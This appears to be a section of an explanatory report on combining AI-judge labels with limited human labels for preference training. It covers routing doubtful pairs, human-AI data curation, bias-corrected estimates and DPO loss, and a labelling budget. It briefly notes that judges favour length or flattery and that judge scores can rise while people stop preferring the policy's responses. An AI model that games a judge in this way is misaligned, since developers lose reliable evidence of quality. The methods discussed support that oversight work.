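If the AI judge is biased, the second design keeps most of that bias. Suppose 10,000 AI labels favour model A 62% of the time, while 500 human labels favour it 54% of the time. Pooling them gives 61.6%, so the human labels have almost no effect. Giving the human labels more weight would help, but the AI labels would then contribute less. The methods below are meant to get more out of the few human labels, either by choosing which pairs people label or by using their answers to correct the AI labels.

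### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Routing means sending people only the pairs that the AI has probably mislabeled. *RLTHF*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a way to find those pairs without knowing the right answers.

GPT-4o first labels the whole dataset, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. For each pair of responses, they then subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns in the other labels. A gap near zero means the reward model learned no clear pattern that supports the label, and a negative gap means it learned something that contradicts the label.

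The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next-lowest ones to people to label. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels with large gaps. Each human label is repeated several times, and many of the doubtful AI labels are left out. The process runs for a few rounds on a random quarter of the data, and the last reward model then labels the whole dataset.

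The researchers trained policies with DPO on the results and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with an SFT model:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on dialogue | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The second and third rows use the same number of human labels, 6% of the full set for dialogue and 7% for summaries. Choosing which pairs people labeled therefore mattered a good deal on dialogue. On summaries, GPT-4o's labels were already nearly as good as the human ones, so there was less to gain.

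How the researchers used the human labels also mattered. When they repeated those labels and left out doubtful AI ones, the reward model's accuracy on dialogue reached 87.7%. With neither step, it rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds.

The 6–7% figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary annotators. The final reward models matched the human labels on 91.8% of dialogue test pairs and 89.6% of summary pairs, while Google's reward models, trained on every human label in similar data, matched only 72–79%. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* puts agreement between annotators on the dialogue data at about 63%. By the calculation used earlier for careless labellers, no model could then match a single annotator much more than 75% of the time. The labels that *RLTHF* treats as human must therefore be far more consistent than the original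 crowdworkers' labels, and noisier labels would correct the reward model more slowly.

Routing can also miss the most harmful errors. If a judge always prefers the longer response, its labels would get large gaps, so routing would not send them to people. The researchers do ask people to check a few of the most confident labels at the start, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. In a set of 40,000 pairs, that is fewer than 40 labels, which is enough to catch a judge that is wrong half the time but not one that is wrong a tenth of the time.

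### People and models curating together

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide AI judges on a much larger scale. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train reward models.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. For each pair, language models described the task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good response would need. Annotators checked these notes and made a final choice. They could use search engines and leading chatbots, but could not let a chatbot decide for them.

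Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They fetched eight similar unlabelled pairs for each one the model got wrong, and fewer for each one it got right but was uncertain about (three if it was 70% confident). AI judges labelled the new pairs after reading similar examples that people had labelled. In the second stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

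The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The filtering was essential, since an early version that added 12 million unfiltered pairs did no better than a model trained only on the small starting set.

To find out what people contributed, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of filtering the data in the first round. AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human annotators raised it by 2.3. A second test varied the help that annotators got:

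| Filtering | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| People who saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with notes written by language models | 72.1 |
| The same, with search engines, chatbots and full instructions | 74.2 |

Each row used a different subset of pairs, and the subsets alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so there is no good evidence that unaided people helped. Nearly all the gain came when people had notes, tools and instructions to verify the responses. These results support paying for careful checks much more strongly than paying for quick opinions.

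The experiment also doesn't show that the checker has to be a person. Liu and colleagues write that they could not afford to run automatic filtering at scale with the best reasoning models of the time, and AI judges have improved a lot since. They note that their annotators followed guidelines instead of stating their own preferences, which made labels more consistent but may have left out minority tastes.

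### Correcting an AI estimate

Developers can also use human labels to measure a judge's bias and subtract it. Statisticians have long used this method, called a difference estimator, in surveys. It requires a large set of AI labels and a smaller random set of pairs that both people and the judge have labelled.

Suppose the judge compares models A and B on 10,000 pairs and gives A a win rate of 62%. On another 500 random pairs from the same source, the judge gives A 61% and people give it 54%. The judge is therefore 7 points too generous to A, and the corrected estimate is

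$$62\% + (54\% - 61\%) = 55\%$$

The size of the bias does not determine how precise this estimate is. What matters more is how often the judge and the people disagree on single pairs. With a disagreement rate $d$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - 0.07^2}{500} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000}}$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the correction, and the second is the uncertainty in the judge's 62%.

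| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels, uncorrected | 62% | 1.0 point, but biased |
| 500 human labels only | 54% | 4.4 points |
| Corrected, 25% disagreement | 55% | 4.4 points |
| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 55% | 2.9 points |

At 25% disagreement, the 10,000 AI labels add nothing. The break-even point in this example is about 24%, so a judge that agrees with people 78% of the time (22% disagreement) would help only slightly. At 10% disagreement, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,160 human labels, more than double the actual 500.

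A developer can do better by giving the AI figures less weight. At 25% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 54% + 0.48 × (62% − 61%), or 54.5%, with a margin of 3.8 points. That is still a small gain from 10,000 labels.

The 500 pairs have to be a random sample. If they were chosen by routing, the correction would be too large, because the judge is wrong on those pairs unusually often. The method corrects only the average and doesn't show which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so it is suited to comparing models, not to cleaning training data.

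### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to training. Instead of a win rate, they correct the DPO loss. If $\hat z$ is the judge's choice on a pair, $z$ the human choice and $\ell$ the DPO loss for a given choice, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

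The first sum runs over $N$ pairs with only AI labels, and the second over $n$ pairs with both kinds. The bracket is zero when the person and the judge agree. If they disagree and the policy favours the judge's choice by a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.47 for the judge's label and 0.97 for the person's, so the bracket is −0.5. Subtracting it raises the total loss, which training can lower by moving the policy towards the person's choice.

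The weight $w$ corrects for the human-labelled pairs having come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It is the product of two ratios, one for each response in the pair. Each ratio is the response's probability under the model that generated the AI-labelled pairs, divided by its probability under the model that generated the human-labelled pairs. If the ratios are 2 and 1.5, the pair counts three times.

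The theory makes several assumptions that a developer should check:

- Both sets of pairs use the same kinds of prompts.
- The human-labelled pairs cover every kind of response in the AI-labelled set. If people have never compared long answers, no weight can correct the judge's taste for them.
- Human labels are independent of one another and represent the preferences that the policy should learn.
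- The Bradley-Terry model describes those preferences.

Under these and some more technical conditions, Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the ideal one. In the stronger version of the result, the part that depends on the number of human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the disagreement rate. Keeping that part the same size therefore takes a quarter as many human labels with a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs as with one that disagrees on 40%.

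The experiments used no human annotators. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the "human" labels for summaries and dialogue, and a model that detects sentiment supplied them for film reviews. The researchers also gave each judge a deliberate bias, such as a preference for longer summaries, which left it agreeing with these target labels only 63–67% of the time. By default, a fifth of the pairs had target labels. The models that supplied the target labels also judged the win rates:

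| Training | Film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| Corrected DPO on mixed labels | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| DPO on target labels only | 89.9% | 81.6% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about half of the gap to clean labels on film reviews and about a third on the other two tasks. When GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training, judged the same policies, the gain was 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, though the dialogue gain is within the margin of error.

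Correcting the loss also made better use of scarce labels than pooling did. On summaries, corrected DPO with target labels on 10% of pairs scored 73.4%, slightly more than ordinary DPO with target labels on 30% (72.5%). With target labels on only 5% of pairs (about 740), the gain over ordinary DPO was 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge but 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna. A second method, based on IPO, was less reliable and did slightly worse than its uncorrected version on summaries judged by GPT-6 Luna.

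These results show that the correction can move a policy towards a known target, but not that it works with people, who disagree with one another far more than a single model disagrees with itself. That disagreement would make the correction less precise and increase the number of labels it needs.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 ordinary human labels, which would cost about $3,000 or more at current prices. The developer has a judge, a large set of unlabelled pairs and an SFT model to improve. This is one reasonable way to divide the labels:

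| Use | Human labels | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the judge on 300 random pairs, with three people labelling each | 900 | Evidence that agreement varies by task; the sample size is a judgement |
| Label doubtful pairs and pairs from reserved domains | 1,000 | One routing study; the choice of domains is partly a judgement |
| Re-check the judge twice, on 250 new pairs each time | 500 | Evidence that policies drift during training; the timing is a judgement |
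| Compare the trained policy with the SFT model | 600 | Repeated evidence that AI scores can mislead |

The first 900 labels go to the agreement test described earlier. With 300 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of about 5 points. If the pairs cover three domains equally, the margin for each is about 8.5 points, so the test will reveal only large problems within a domain. The developer should also check whether the judge's errors favor one kind of response. An unbiased judge would pick the longer response in about 30 of 60 disagreements, so a judge that picked it in 45 has a length bias.

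Next, the developer has to decide which domains people should still label. Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a model's mistakes can seriously harm people. They base this on risk, since they did not test AI judges in those fields. The evidence is better for having specialists label expert questions on which the AI judge agrees with them much less than they agree with one another, and for labelling safety separately from helpfulness.

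Preferences that differ from the mainstream are another candidate for human labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* examines PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a pretrained Llama model, the average internal activations for chosen and rejected responses differed clearly, but much of that difference was gone in the version trained as a chat assistant. This is indirect evidence that chat models may be poor judges for people with other preferences. The study's probe can remedy this with at most 500 labels from the group in question, which it uses to label 50,000 more pairs. For mathematics and code with checkable answers, a program can test correctness, so neither people nor an AI judge need to assess it.

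The rest of the 1,000 labels should go to doubtful pairs, selected by a method like the one in *RLTHF*. Annotators should get search tools and enough time to verify facts, even if this means fewer labels. The results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* support that choice, although they are for reward models, not finished policies. Experts cost much more than ordinary annotators, so reserving a domain for them may use up this part of the budget quickly.

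A developer should re-check the judge whenever its version or prompt changes, when users start asking for something new, and after the policy's responses have changed noticeably. For a live judge, that means at least once in the middle of training. The sample must consist of the policy's current responses, and 250 pairs will usually reveal a ten-point fall in agreement but not a five-point one.

Three results should stop the use of the judge, at least for the domain concerned. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the developer should set them before seeing the results:

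1. The judge agrees with a person clearly less often than another person does, by more than the margin of error. Those pairs should go to people until a better judge passes the same test.
2. Its errors mostly favour one feature, such as length or flattery, and a new prompt does not fix this on fresh pairs.
3. The judge's scores rise during training while people stop preferring the policy's responses or find more of them wrong. The developer should then go back to an earlier checkpoint.

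The developer should keep 600 labels for the final test. They give a win rate with a margin of error of 4 points, and raters should also check whether the responses are correct. If the budget shrinks, the developer should cut the routed labels first and these 600 last, because an imperfect training set can still produce a good policy, but the developer needs the final test to know whether it has.
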